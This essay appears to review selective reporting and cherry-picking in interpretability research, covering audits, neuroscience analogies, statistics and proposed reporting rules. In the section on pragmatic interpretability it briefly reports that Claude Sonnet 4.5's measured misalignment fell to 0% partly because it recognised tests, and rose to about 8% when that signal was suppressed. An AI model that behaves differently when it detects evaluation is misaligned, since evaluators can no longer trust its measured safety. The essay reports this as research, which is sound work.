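Nobody seems to have counted how many interpretability papers report several training seeds, mention discarded runs, show randomly drawn components or include negative results. The share of papers that filter out hard cases is therefore unknown. Researchers who know the literature have given impressions rather than measured rates. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of methods for studying the inner structure of networks, called cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive", and Biderman and colleagues wrote that most circuit analysis covers a single model.

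### Two small audits

The closest attempt at a count is by Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. They checked ten papers for statements of the assumptions behind their causal claims. For example, concluding from a patch that the network normally relies on the patched component assumes that the patch doesn't also activate a parallel pathway that is usually idle. None of the papers had a section devoted to such assumptions, and seven neither tested an assumption nor discussed how the conclusion would change if one failed.

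Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so these figures don't estimate a rate for the field. Even in a random sample, finding no section on assumptions in ten papers would be compatible with up to 26% of all papers having one. In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. They also found no section on assumptions, but an abstract would rarely reveal one. The coders agreed on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions in only 57% of cases. They also disagreed on whether some papers treated a successful test as proof of a cause. The count was either 19 or 26 of the 30, depending on how Lin and Liu settled those disagreements.

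In a narrower audit, *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) reviewed five papers in which researchers switch off one sparse-autoencoder feature and measure how much the model's output changes. A feature activates on many tokens, so researchers have to choose where to measure, and they usually choose the token where it activates most strongly. In one of the five papers, the researchers measured at a single hand-picked token. Noël did not find the position stated in the other four.

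To see whether this matters, Noël trained six autoencoders from the same starting weights on each of two small Gemma models. Any two of the six selected the same token for a given feature only 13.9% of the time in one model and 11.3% in the other. As a result, the importance of individual features seemed to vary between autoencoders. Differences between autoencoders accounted for 7.6% and 11.9% of the variation in the measured effects, and for about zero and 2.4% when Noël measured all six at the same tokens.

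Noël's comparison had to exclude some features because they never activated in all six autoencoders at a common token. Noël kept 55% of the features in one model and 35% in the other, reported both figures, and applied the filter to both sides of the comparison. Features that passed only when Noël used more text showed more disagreement than those that passed earlier, so the filter probably made the disagreement look smaller than it is.

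### Why dropped cases are hard to count

Noël stresses that such an audit records what papers report, which may differ from what the researchers did. An earlier draft of the same paper used the common token without mentioning it, because it "did not look like a choice". Researchers can fail to report a check they ran as easily as a case they dropped.

A dropped case usually leaves no trace in the finished paper. Noël is unusual in reporting that five claims were withdrawn during the project and that two further explanations failed before they reached a draft. Every proposed mechanism that had held up on 96 text sequences failed on 384. Lan and colleagues note that papers often leave out minor negative results and replications. Some of these appear in comments on the forum LessWrong or on X, but not all such discussions are archived as neatly as those on LessWrong.

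The same phrase can also describe very different selection rules. "We show a representative example" may mean that the example was drawn at random, had the median score, looked typical to someone who had seen fifty others, was the clearest of the fifty, or was the only one anyone examined. An auditor who codes all of these as "representative example shown" would learn almost nothing about how the examples were selected.

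Checklists don't solve this, because authors fill them in themselves. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that software can check whether a paper claims to report error bars, but not whether those error bars come from real runs. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* concludes that, for explanations of automated decisions, after-the-fact checks for cherry-picking are not enough by themselves. Auditors of interpretability papers would therefore have to question the authors as well as read their work.

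Selection can happen even when no single team selects among its own models. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) suggests that groups competing on similar problems may together search for lucky seeds without knowing it. If ten teams each train one network and only the team with a clean result publishes, that team can truthfully report that it discarded nothing.

### Counts from neighbouring fields

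Older audits of language research suggest that researchers seldom studied variation between seeds. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) classified 85 articles published between 2015 and 2021. Of these, 24 used a single fixed seed, and only 12 examined how much the results depended on the seed. Bethard found the articles by searching for the phrases "random seed" and "neural network", which misses papers that never mention a seed. Many of those probably used only one, so the true share of single-seed papers was probably higher.

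Another 12 articles report training networks from several seeds and keeping the best one. Bethard considers this safe, and it is when the aim is to build an accurate system. But if someone later explains how that network works and generalises the explanation to other networks, keeping the best one becomes a selection rule. How to classify a practice therefore depends on the claim it supports.

Reviews have counted how researchers test their explanations in explainable AI, a broader field that includes methods for explaining individual decisions. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. Some quantitative test appeared in 58% of the papers. A third, a share that fell over the period, supported their method only with anecdotal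 evidence, meaning individual examples that look convincing. Those examples weren't necessarily cherry-picked, but readers had no numbers to judge how typical they were.

The same review found that 22% of the papers tested explanations on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) puts the share at 0.7%. It searched for papers whose wording suggested human participants and found that 54% of the 237 relevant ones had evaluated explanations with people. It then divided the number that had by the size of the whole explainable-AI literature, which counts every paper without such wording as having no human evaluation. The three percentages differ mainly because their denominators differ, and an audit of filtering could easily produce a similar range.

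Evidence on publication bias is also indirect. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow. 93% of the articles claimed to beat traditional methods, but 79% of those claims relied on weak comparisons. The paper also cites a psychology comparison of ordinary papers and registered reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. Results were positive in 96% of 152 ordinary papers and 44% of 71 registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, so publication rules may not explain the whole gap.

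Interpretability has no comparable figure. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) argues, without presenting data, that the bias would favor methods whose explanations match people's expectations. People understand and trust such explanations, so these methods would do well in user tests. Researchers would then publish and imitate them, even if other methods described the network more accurately.

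### Studies that reported their totals

Several of the studies discussed earlier gave enough information to compare the cases they started with to those they explained. The table uses each study's own standard for "explained", which ranges from a rough match to a mathematical guarantee.

| Study and type of case | Trained or available | Analysed | Explained | Was the selection rule stated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
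| Chughtai and colleagues, networks on seven groups | 56 | 56 | 56 | Partly; no count of failed runs in a related test of network size |
| Stander and colleagues, networks on S₅ | 128 listed | 128 | 126 with unchanged accuracy | Yes, fully trained networks only, but with no count of any discarded |
| Wu and colleagues, networks on S₅ | 100 | 100 | 45 | Yes, all runs |
| He and colleagues, recurrent networks | 30 | 30 | 30, of which 10 had a two-unit circuit | Yes, all runs |
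| Trott, Pythia networks | 36 | 36 | 36, for timing only | Yes, all released seeds at four sizes |
| Schaffer and colleagues, small image models | 243 | 232 | No full count | Yes, converged runs only |
| OpenAI, neurons in GPT-2 XL | 307,200 | 307,200 | Just over 1,000 | Yes, all neurons |
| Bricken and colleagues, autoencoder features | 4,096 | 3,636 | No full count | Yes, by how often a feature activates |
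| Lindsey and colleagues, prompts | Not given | Not given | About a quarter | Yes, published examples are successes |

The table favours teams that report carefully, because a paper that describes one network and doesn't mention any others couldn't supply the numbers for a row. Averaging the "explained" column would be meaningless, both because these studies are not a random sample of the literature and because their standards differ so much.

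### How neuroscientists measured a similar bias

Neuroscientists have faced the same problem with V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. By the early 2000s, textbooks had a standard account of how its neurons respond to bars, edges and patterns of stripes. Bruno Olshausen and David Field argued that this account rested on a biased sample. Olshausen, in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, a talk based on their work, estimated how many neurons researchers had missed:

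- 5–10% because their electrical signals were too small for an electrode to pick up easily
- 5–10% because they didn't seem to respond to visual stimuli
- 50–60% because they fired too rarely

Adding these up leaves 20–40% of neurons adequately studied. Olshausen allowed for overlap between the groups and settled on 40% as a generous estimate.

The largest loss comes from an assumption about firing rates. Olshausen modelled them with an exponential distribution, in which most neurons are quiet and a few are very active. If the average rate is μ and researchers miss every neuron that fires more slowly than t, then

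share recorded = e^(−t/μ), and average rate recorded = μ + t.

Suppose that neurons fire once per second on average and researchers miss those that fire less than 0.9 times per second. With this fairly modest threshold, they would record only 41% of the neurons and measure an average rate of 1.9 per second, almost twice the true one, which would badly distort their picture of a typical neuron.

In another version of the talk, Olshausen combined this estimate with a second one, that the standard models explained 30–40% of the variation in responses of the neurons researchers had studied. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.3–0.4 gives 12–16%, which leaves about 85% of V1's function unexplained, Olshausen's headline figure. This calculation assumes that the models explain nothing about the neurons nobody had recorded, as in the worst-case bound for missing training runs. If the models described those neurons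 as well as the others, the unexplained part would be 60–70%.

Olshausen also blamed the emphasis on "telling a story" in scientific papers, which encourages scientists to show where a theory fits the data rather than where it fits badly. The choice of stimuli added to the problem, because researchers often searched for the pattern that best drove each neuron before they started measuring.

The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, later surveyed the visual cortex of mice, showing every animal the same set of stimuli and recording more than 63,000 neurons across six areas. *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* explains that much of the foundational work had used stimuli tuned by hand to individual neurons, and that the field lacked unbiased, large-scale surveys. The institute's researchers grouped the neurons by whether they responded consistently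 to repeats of the same stimulus, and checked the grouping against models of visual responses.

The largest group didn't respond reliably to any of the stimuli, and it made up a growing share of neurons in the higher visual areas. Technology Networks' *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way We Thought* gives the share of neurons that don't fit the earlier picture. That figure doesn't confirm Olshausen's 85%, which is an estimate of how much of V1's function was unexplained. The survey also covered several areas besides V1, and it was done in mice, whose vision may work very differently from that of humans, as one of the institute's researchers acknowledged.

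The survey let others count the neurons that fit no existing description by making them a category in a public dataset. Earlier researchers who found such a neuron might have moved the electrode and tried another cell. Interpretability researchers could do a survey like this more easily because they can record every neuron in a network, though discarded training runs are harder to recover. OpenAI's release of all its neuron descriptions was a survey of this kind.

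### An audit that could be done

An audit would start with a list of every paper and research post from a given year that claims to explain how a trained network computes something. The list should cover major conferences, their workshops, preprints, company research pages and forums such as LessWrong, because interpretability researchers publish in all of them. Auditors should build it without search terms such as "seed" or "cherry-picking", which would favour authors who had thought about the problem. They would then draw papers at random and record whether each makes a claim about one network, a class of networks or a method.

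Two people should code each paper independently from the full text and appendices. Lin and Liu's experience suggests that coders should look for numbers and explicit statements rather than judge how well a paper discusses its limits. "Not stated" needs a separate code from zero. For each item, the auditors would also ask the authors about what the paper couldn't show.

| Item | What to code from the paper | What to ask the authors |
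|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Number trained, analysed and explained | How many did you train in total, including pilot runs, and why did you drop any? |
| Seeds | Whether the training seed or the analysis seed varied | Did you look at other seeds before choosing these? |
| Checkpoints | Which ones, and the reason given | Did you examine any others? |
| Components and examples | Whether the paper shows a random sample | How many did you look at before choosing the ones in the figures? |
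| Tasks and prompts | Number reported and the reason for choosing them | Which did you try and abandon? |
| Negative results | Whether the paper reports any | Which did you leave out? |

Asking researchers can work, since Vul and colleagues got replies about 53 of their 55 brain-imaging articles. Questions about discarded work may get fewer replies, especially from the teams that discarded the most. Suppose the auditors write to 96 teams, one per paper, and 77 reply, with 31 saying they dropped cases without mentioning it. That is 40% of the replies, but the share in the whole sample could be anywhere from 32% to 52%, depending on the 19 teams that didn't answer.

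The number of papers needed to estimate a rate p to within a margin d, at 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d².

In the worst case, p = 0.5, a margin of ten percentage points requires about 96 papers and a margin of five points requires about 384. If the true rate were 10%, about 35 papers would be enough for the ten-point margin, but the auditors can't know the rate in advance. If the full list contained only 400 papers, a standard correction for small populations would reduce the 96 to 78.

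These numbers apply to one rate for the whole sample. Comparing the three kinds of claim with the same precision would take about 96 papers of each kind, or 288 in total. The sample would also need to be larger for questions that apply to only some of the papers. If a third of the papers trained more than one network, auditors would need to code about 288 to find 96 that could have dropped a training run.

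Even a complete audit of published papers would miss the projects that never became papers. Counting them requires a list of projects compiled before anyone knew the results, such as the interpretability grants that a funder awarded in one year. Auditors could then check how many led to a publication and ask what happened to the rest.

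## Reporting rules that show what was not explained

If researchers don't record what they leave out as they work, auditors have to reconstruct it, sometimes years later and from people who may not remember. Each of the following reporting rules exposes a different kind of filtering, but a determined team can get around any of them.

### A count at every stage

Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients drop out of trials. Since 1996, a guideline called CONSORT has listed what the report of a randomised trial should contain. The current version, the *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025), has a 30-item checklist and a diagram showing how many participants reached each stage of the trial. The companion *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025) states that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done".

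An interpretability paper could report separately how many networks the team started training, finished training, judged to have learned the task, analysed and explained. It could do the same for neurons, features, prompts and behaviours. These counts show at which stage cases dropped out, and they take almost no work if the team keeps a log from the first day.

A team can make the count look better by starting it late. If it calls its first 30 networks "pilot runs" and begins the diagram with the 31st, readers won't learn about the failures among the 30. A vague reason for exclusion, such as "did not converge", could describe a network that learned nothing or one that reached 98% accuracy, so the paper should give the accuracy of each excluded network.

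### A selection rule fixed before the analysis

Researchers *pre-register* a study by making a timestamped record of their predictions, exclusions and thresholds before they see the results. This prevents them from adjusting the selection rule until the remaining cases look good.

In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) studied small language models that learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she" and then stopped doing so later in the same training run. They published the outcomes of all 42 of their registered predictions: 22 were right, 12 were wrong and 8 could not be scored because a measurement or experiment had failed a validity check. The predictions were right in 65% of the scored cases, but the figure for all 42 could be from 52% to 71%, depending on the 8 unscored predictions. Researchers can hide failures by inventing validity checks afterwards, but Li and Sreedhar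 had fixed theirs in advance, and one check removed a prediction that would otherwise have counted as correct.

Researchers can also decide in advance how they will describe a failure. For *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), the team wrote beforehand the claims it would publish for each possible outcome. All three first-stage tests failed, and the team followed the text it had prepared for that case. Mahale drafted two abstracts before the main experiment, one for each direction the result could take. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) reports a result opposite to its registered prediction about a geometric property of sparse-autoencoder features. Without the registration, readers could not have known that the researchers expected the opposite.

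Registration takes time, and a team may commit to a poor threshold. It can still change the plan if it reports the change. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) reports amending one plan seven minutes after registering it, following two short trial runs but before any evaluation.

A dishonest team could look at its data before registering, or register several plans and mention only the one that worked. In two of the three studies in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, the software opened the test data only if the registered plan was in place and unmodified, and the team opened each test set only once. This prevents early looks at those data, but a plan can still be too vague, for example if it lets the team exclude "unusual" networks.

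### Random samples and worst cases

A random sample next to the chosen examples shows readers what a typical component looks like. If a share u of a network's neurons has no clear explanation, the chance that a random sample of n neurons includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − u)ⁿ.

A random sample of ten neurons has a 97% chance of including at least one unexplained neuron if 30% of the population is unexplained, and a 65% chance if 10% is. The main drawback of sampling is the labour required when people have to judge each neuron by hand.

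A team could keep drawing samples until it gets a flattering one. If 30% of neurons are unexplained, about one in 35 random samples of ten neurons will contain no unexplained ones, and a computer can draw that many samples almost instantly. The team should therefore fix the sampling seed in advance. *TypedCSIP* (2026), a study of AI models that detect conflicts between Chinese laws, did this for its training seeds. Its team calculated 18 seeds and 12 backups from the digital fingerprint of an earlier registration, so nobody could choose them for their results.

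Small random samples usually miss rare failures. If 1% of neurons are badly explained, a sample of ten has only about a 10% chance of including one. Showing the lowest-scoring cases solves this and takes little more than an extra row in a figure. Lan and colleagues also recommend that auditors check whether a study used random or complete data and reported negative cases. The ranking should include every case counted and use the paper's main score. Otherwise, a team could show the "worst" of the cases that passed, or rank cases by a measure that makes failures look mild.

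### New seeds after the explanation is fixed

Researchers should test a finished explanation on networks that played no part in developing it. This exposes explanations that fit only the network they were developed on. For small networks, this takes little extra compute. Li and Sreedhar chose three additional training seeds in advance, trained the networks and set them aside without looking at the results. Until someone analyses those networks, they provide no evidence for or against the paper's claims.

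If retraining is impossible, new data can still test part of a claim. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a study of the language model Mamba-2, repeated 102 of its experimental conditions on a second collection of text. One pattern, involving line breaks, was specific to the first collection, so the paper downgraded that claim.

A team that revises its explanation after seeing five failures needs to test the revised version on networks trained from new seeds, because the earlier networks influenced the revision. It should also set the accuracy cutoff before training the new networks.

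### Several defensible analysis settings

Mahale tested thousands of settings on the name-completion task in a *multiverse analysis*. Researchers using this method repeat a study with every reasonable combination of settings and report all the results, which exposes findings that depend on one analyst's choices.

Mahale wanted to know whether circuits are reliable enough to serve as evidence under the EU's AI Act, which requires documentation of how high-risk AI systems work. Let π be the share of settings that lead to the most common conclusion. Mahale's proposed rule accepts the evidence if

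π ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the amount of disagreement that a regulator will tolerate. The loosest tolerance Mahale considered was 20%, which requires 80% agreement. The most common conclusion reached only 41%, and even when the conclusion had just two possible versions, agreement was 73%.

*CIRCUS* (2026) applies the same idea to individual connections. It counts how often each connection appears across a range of settings, then sorts the connections into a stable core, a group that depends on the settings, and noise. Readers can see which parts of the diagram another analyst would probably have found. The experiments covered only short factual prompts and models with one to two billion parameters.

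Multiverse analyses can require a lot of computation. Mahale's needed 1,320 circuit searches, even on a very small model. These analyses can also mislead, since a team could make a result look stable by choosing settings that hardly differ. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide a real effect, and that AI tools could generate many analyses from which researchers pick the result they want. Researchers can avoid inventing alternatives by taking every option from published software, as Mahale did, but Mahale acknowledges that the software lacked at least one defensible method.

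### What the remainder can do

A paper should report which inputs its explanation fails on and how well the network performs when the explained part is removed. An example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that the second can't be inferred from high faithfulness.

A network could receive a 0 or a 1, copy it to two units, A and B, and output 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only A would reproduce every answer, and so would a circuit containing only B. A team that found only the first circuit could report 100% faithfulness and wrongly dismiss B as an irrelevant remainder.

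The team can find the complete mechanism by changing one unit at a time:

- When the input is 0, setting A to 1 changes the network's output to 1. A circuit containing only B wrongly predicts 0.
- When the input is 1, setting A to 0 leaves the output at 1. A circuit containing only A wrongly predicts 0.

Only the circuit with both units predicts the result every time. In a real network, a simple first step is to measure performance with only the explained part and then with only the rest, which usually takes a few extra runs of the model. The team should report the accuracy or loss as well as any percentage.

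### Why a high explained share needs a baseline

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. An analysis common at the time found brain activity that seemed related to the task. The researchers had tested so many small regions that some appeared significant by chance, and a standard statistical correction would have removed those results.

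*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the same problem in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Its main demonstration uses *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. The team trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing. But when the team repeated the analysis on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, no layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although the later layers showed an upward trend.

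A random network can pass on information from its input. When the team probed for parts of speech, only the trained model's middle layers did better than the random layers. The other layers also contained the information, but much of it was already available from the input words.

Baselines can also support a finding. In a small Pythia model, probes on the model's initial representation of a place's name explained about 45% of the variation in the place's location. After layers with random weights had processed the names, the figure fell to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had added or preserved geographical information.

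Other methods have similar problems. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on both kinds of network. In many settings, features from the random networks had description and reconstruction scores similar to those from the trained ones. Leavitt and Morcos describe earlier work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier. Many methods produced nearly the same map after researchers randomised the classifier, and some maps looked much like the output of an edge detector.

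An invented example shows how much this matters for an explained share. Suppose that 90% of a trained network's features pass a test, but so do 80% of the features from a random network. If every genuine explanation passes and the rest pass as often as in the random network, then the share of genuine explanations is

(0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 50%.

To test whether a result is better than chance, the *Dead Salmons* team proposes analysing B random networks in the same way and calculating

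p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value just below 5%. Some baselines need even less computation, such as shuffling the labels or giving a single layer random weights. Each tests something different, so a team could choose one that is easy to beat, as guessing was in the film-review experiment. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses another kind of control, which keeps the trained language model but fixes part of the autoencoder at or near random values. If the ordinary autoencoder scores no better than this control, its high score isn't evidence that it learned meaningful features.

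### Explanations as estimates

The *Dead Salmons* team wants researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate that could be wrong. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they considered and how they measure errors. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

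where q stands for each question and D measures how far apart the two answers are. A question might be what the network would output if researchers set a certain neuron to zero. The researchers should report the remaining error, its uncertainty, and any other explanations that fit equally well.

This doesn't stop a team from choosing questions that its favourite explanation answers well, but it makes the choice visible. The *Dead Salmons* team doesn't expect every paper to use the notation, only to report baselines, uncertainty and the scope of its claims.

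### A report on 20 training runs

Suppose a team trains 20 small networks to add numbers, using seeds it fixed in advance. It develops an explanation on four networks and keeps the other 16 for testing. Before looking inside those 16, the team decides that a network has learned the task if it reaches 99% accuracy, and that the explanation succeeds on a network if it reproduces at least 90% of that network's answers to new sums, including the wrong ones.

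| Stage | Networks | Reason for the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Started training | 20 | |
| Reserved for testing | 16 | The team used 4 to develop the explanation |
| Finished training | 15 | A disk failure destroyed 1 |
| Learned the task | 14 | 1 reached only 71% accuracy |
| Analysed | 14 | |
| Explained | 9 | The explanation scored below 90% on 5 |

The explained share is 9 out of 14, or 64%. For a 95% interval, the team finds the true share at which nine or more successes would have a chance of only 2.5%, which is 35%. The share at which nine or fewer would have that chance is 87%. The team may therefore write:

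> Our explanation fits 9 of 14 newly trained networks that learned the task (64%, 95% interval 35% to 87%). We cannot yet explain the other five.

The paper may not claim that the explanation fits "most" networks trained this way, because the interval includes shares below 50%. Ruling those out at the same success rate would take roughly 60 test networks. The lost network makes little difference. If it had learned the task, the share would be 60% or 67%, depending on whether the explanation fitted it.

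The report also describes the five failures, in which the explanation reproduced an average of 58% of answers, compared with 96% in the nine successes. Two of the failures scored 86% and 88%, and the other three scored below 50%. If the team had lowered its threshold to 85% after seeing these scores, it could have claimed 11 successes out of 14. When it applied the same procedure to 14 untrained networks, none passed.

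A selective report on the same work would look much better. The explanation also fits the four networks the team used to develop it. The team could add these to the nine successes, leave out the failures, and report 13 out of 13, with an interval from 75% to 100%.

### Rules for a study of one large model

Researchers can't retrain the largest models many times, but most of the rules don't require it. For questions about seeds, Trott suggests using public model families such as Pythia and OLMo 2. For a study of one large model, a reasonable minimum would be:

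1. Name the model and checkpoint, say whether the team looked at others, and limit the claims to those it studied.
2. Give the number of behaviours, prompts and components the team tried, including those it abandoned, and the number it explained.
3. Fix the explanation and the test for success, then use new prompts.
4. Show a random sample and the lowest-scoring cases next to the chosen examples.
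5. Repeat the main analysis with several defensible settings.
6. Report performance with only the explained part, and with only the rest.
7. Compare the result with at least one baseline, such as shuffled labels or a layer with random weights.

Even a complete report of this kind supports no claim about how often training produces the mechanism.

### Would strict rules discourage exploration?

Researchers often don't know what they are looking for until they find it, so requiring a registered plan for every experiment would do real harm. *Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work from its proposals. Lan and colleagues want minimal guidelines that the community can revise, and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

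Researchers can explore freely if they label the results as exploratory, a remedy that comes from the debate over circular analysis and works here too. Li and Sreedhar report analyses that they thought of after seeing their data and mark them as such, as does *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*. Labeling seems a small burden, although it may put authors at a disadvantage if reviewers prefer papers that appear to leave nothing unresolved.

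### Judging a method by its usefulness

Some researchers doubt that completeness is the right goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why his team at Google DeepMind moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team's essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, recommends judging work by *proxy tasks*, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a larger safety goal.

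One of its examples comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers weakened the internal signal linked to this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers could tell that the original result was misleading without fully explaining the model.

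The DeepMind team also thinks it lost time in 2024 by judging sparse autoencoders mainly on how well they reconstructed activations. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly didn't. Testing whether an autoencoder is useful can therefore reveal a weakness that a high explained share would hide.

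This is a strong argument against demanding completeness from every study, but claims of usefulness should follow some of the same rules. If a method helps with one task, readers need to know how many other tasks the team tried and whether a simpler method would have worked as well. *Dead Salmons* points out that a test of usefulness without a baseline can also produce false successes. The DeepMind essay recommends trying simple methods first, and warns that a lie detector could do well on a test by catching only explicit admissions.

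Usefulness is also not enough when someone wants to rule out a danger, because that requires knowing how often the method misses one.

### Who has adopted such rules

No conference, benchmark or laboratory appears to require the full set. In 2026, Lan and colleagues wrote that the field still had no widely accepted and consistently enforced way to audit its experiments. That November, Barez and colleagues proposed a common framework for evaluating interpretability claims and described the field's standards as still evolving.

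Among venues, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, has come closest to such a rule. Its *Call for Papers* announces a special track for studies that reproduce established results, and encourages random baselines, effect sizes and tests on other models and datasets. BlackboxNLP (2026) also organised a reproducibility challenge, partly because negative and narrowly focused results often have nowhere to be published. Both are voluntary, and neither requires researchers to report how many cases they dropped from ordinary papers.

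Automated checks may make some rules easier to enforce. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) introduces a system that evaluates interpretability studies by running their code as well as reading their text. The system examined 30 studies by people and AI agents and found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. It can check whether the reported results follow from the files it receives, but it can't count the networks that a team never included.
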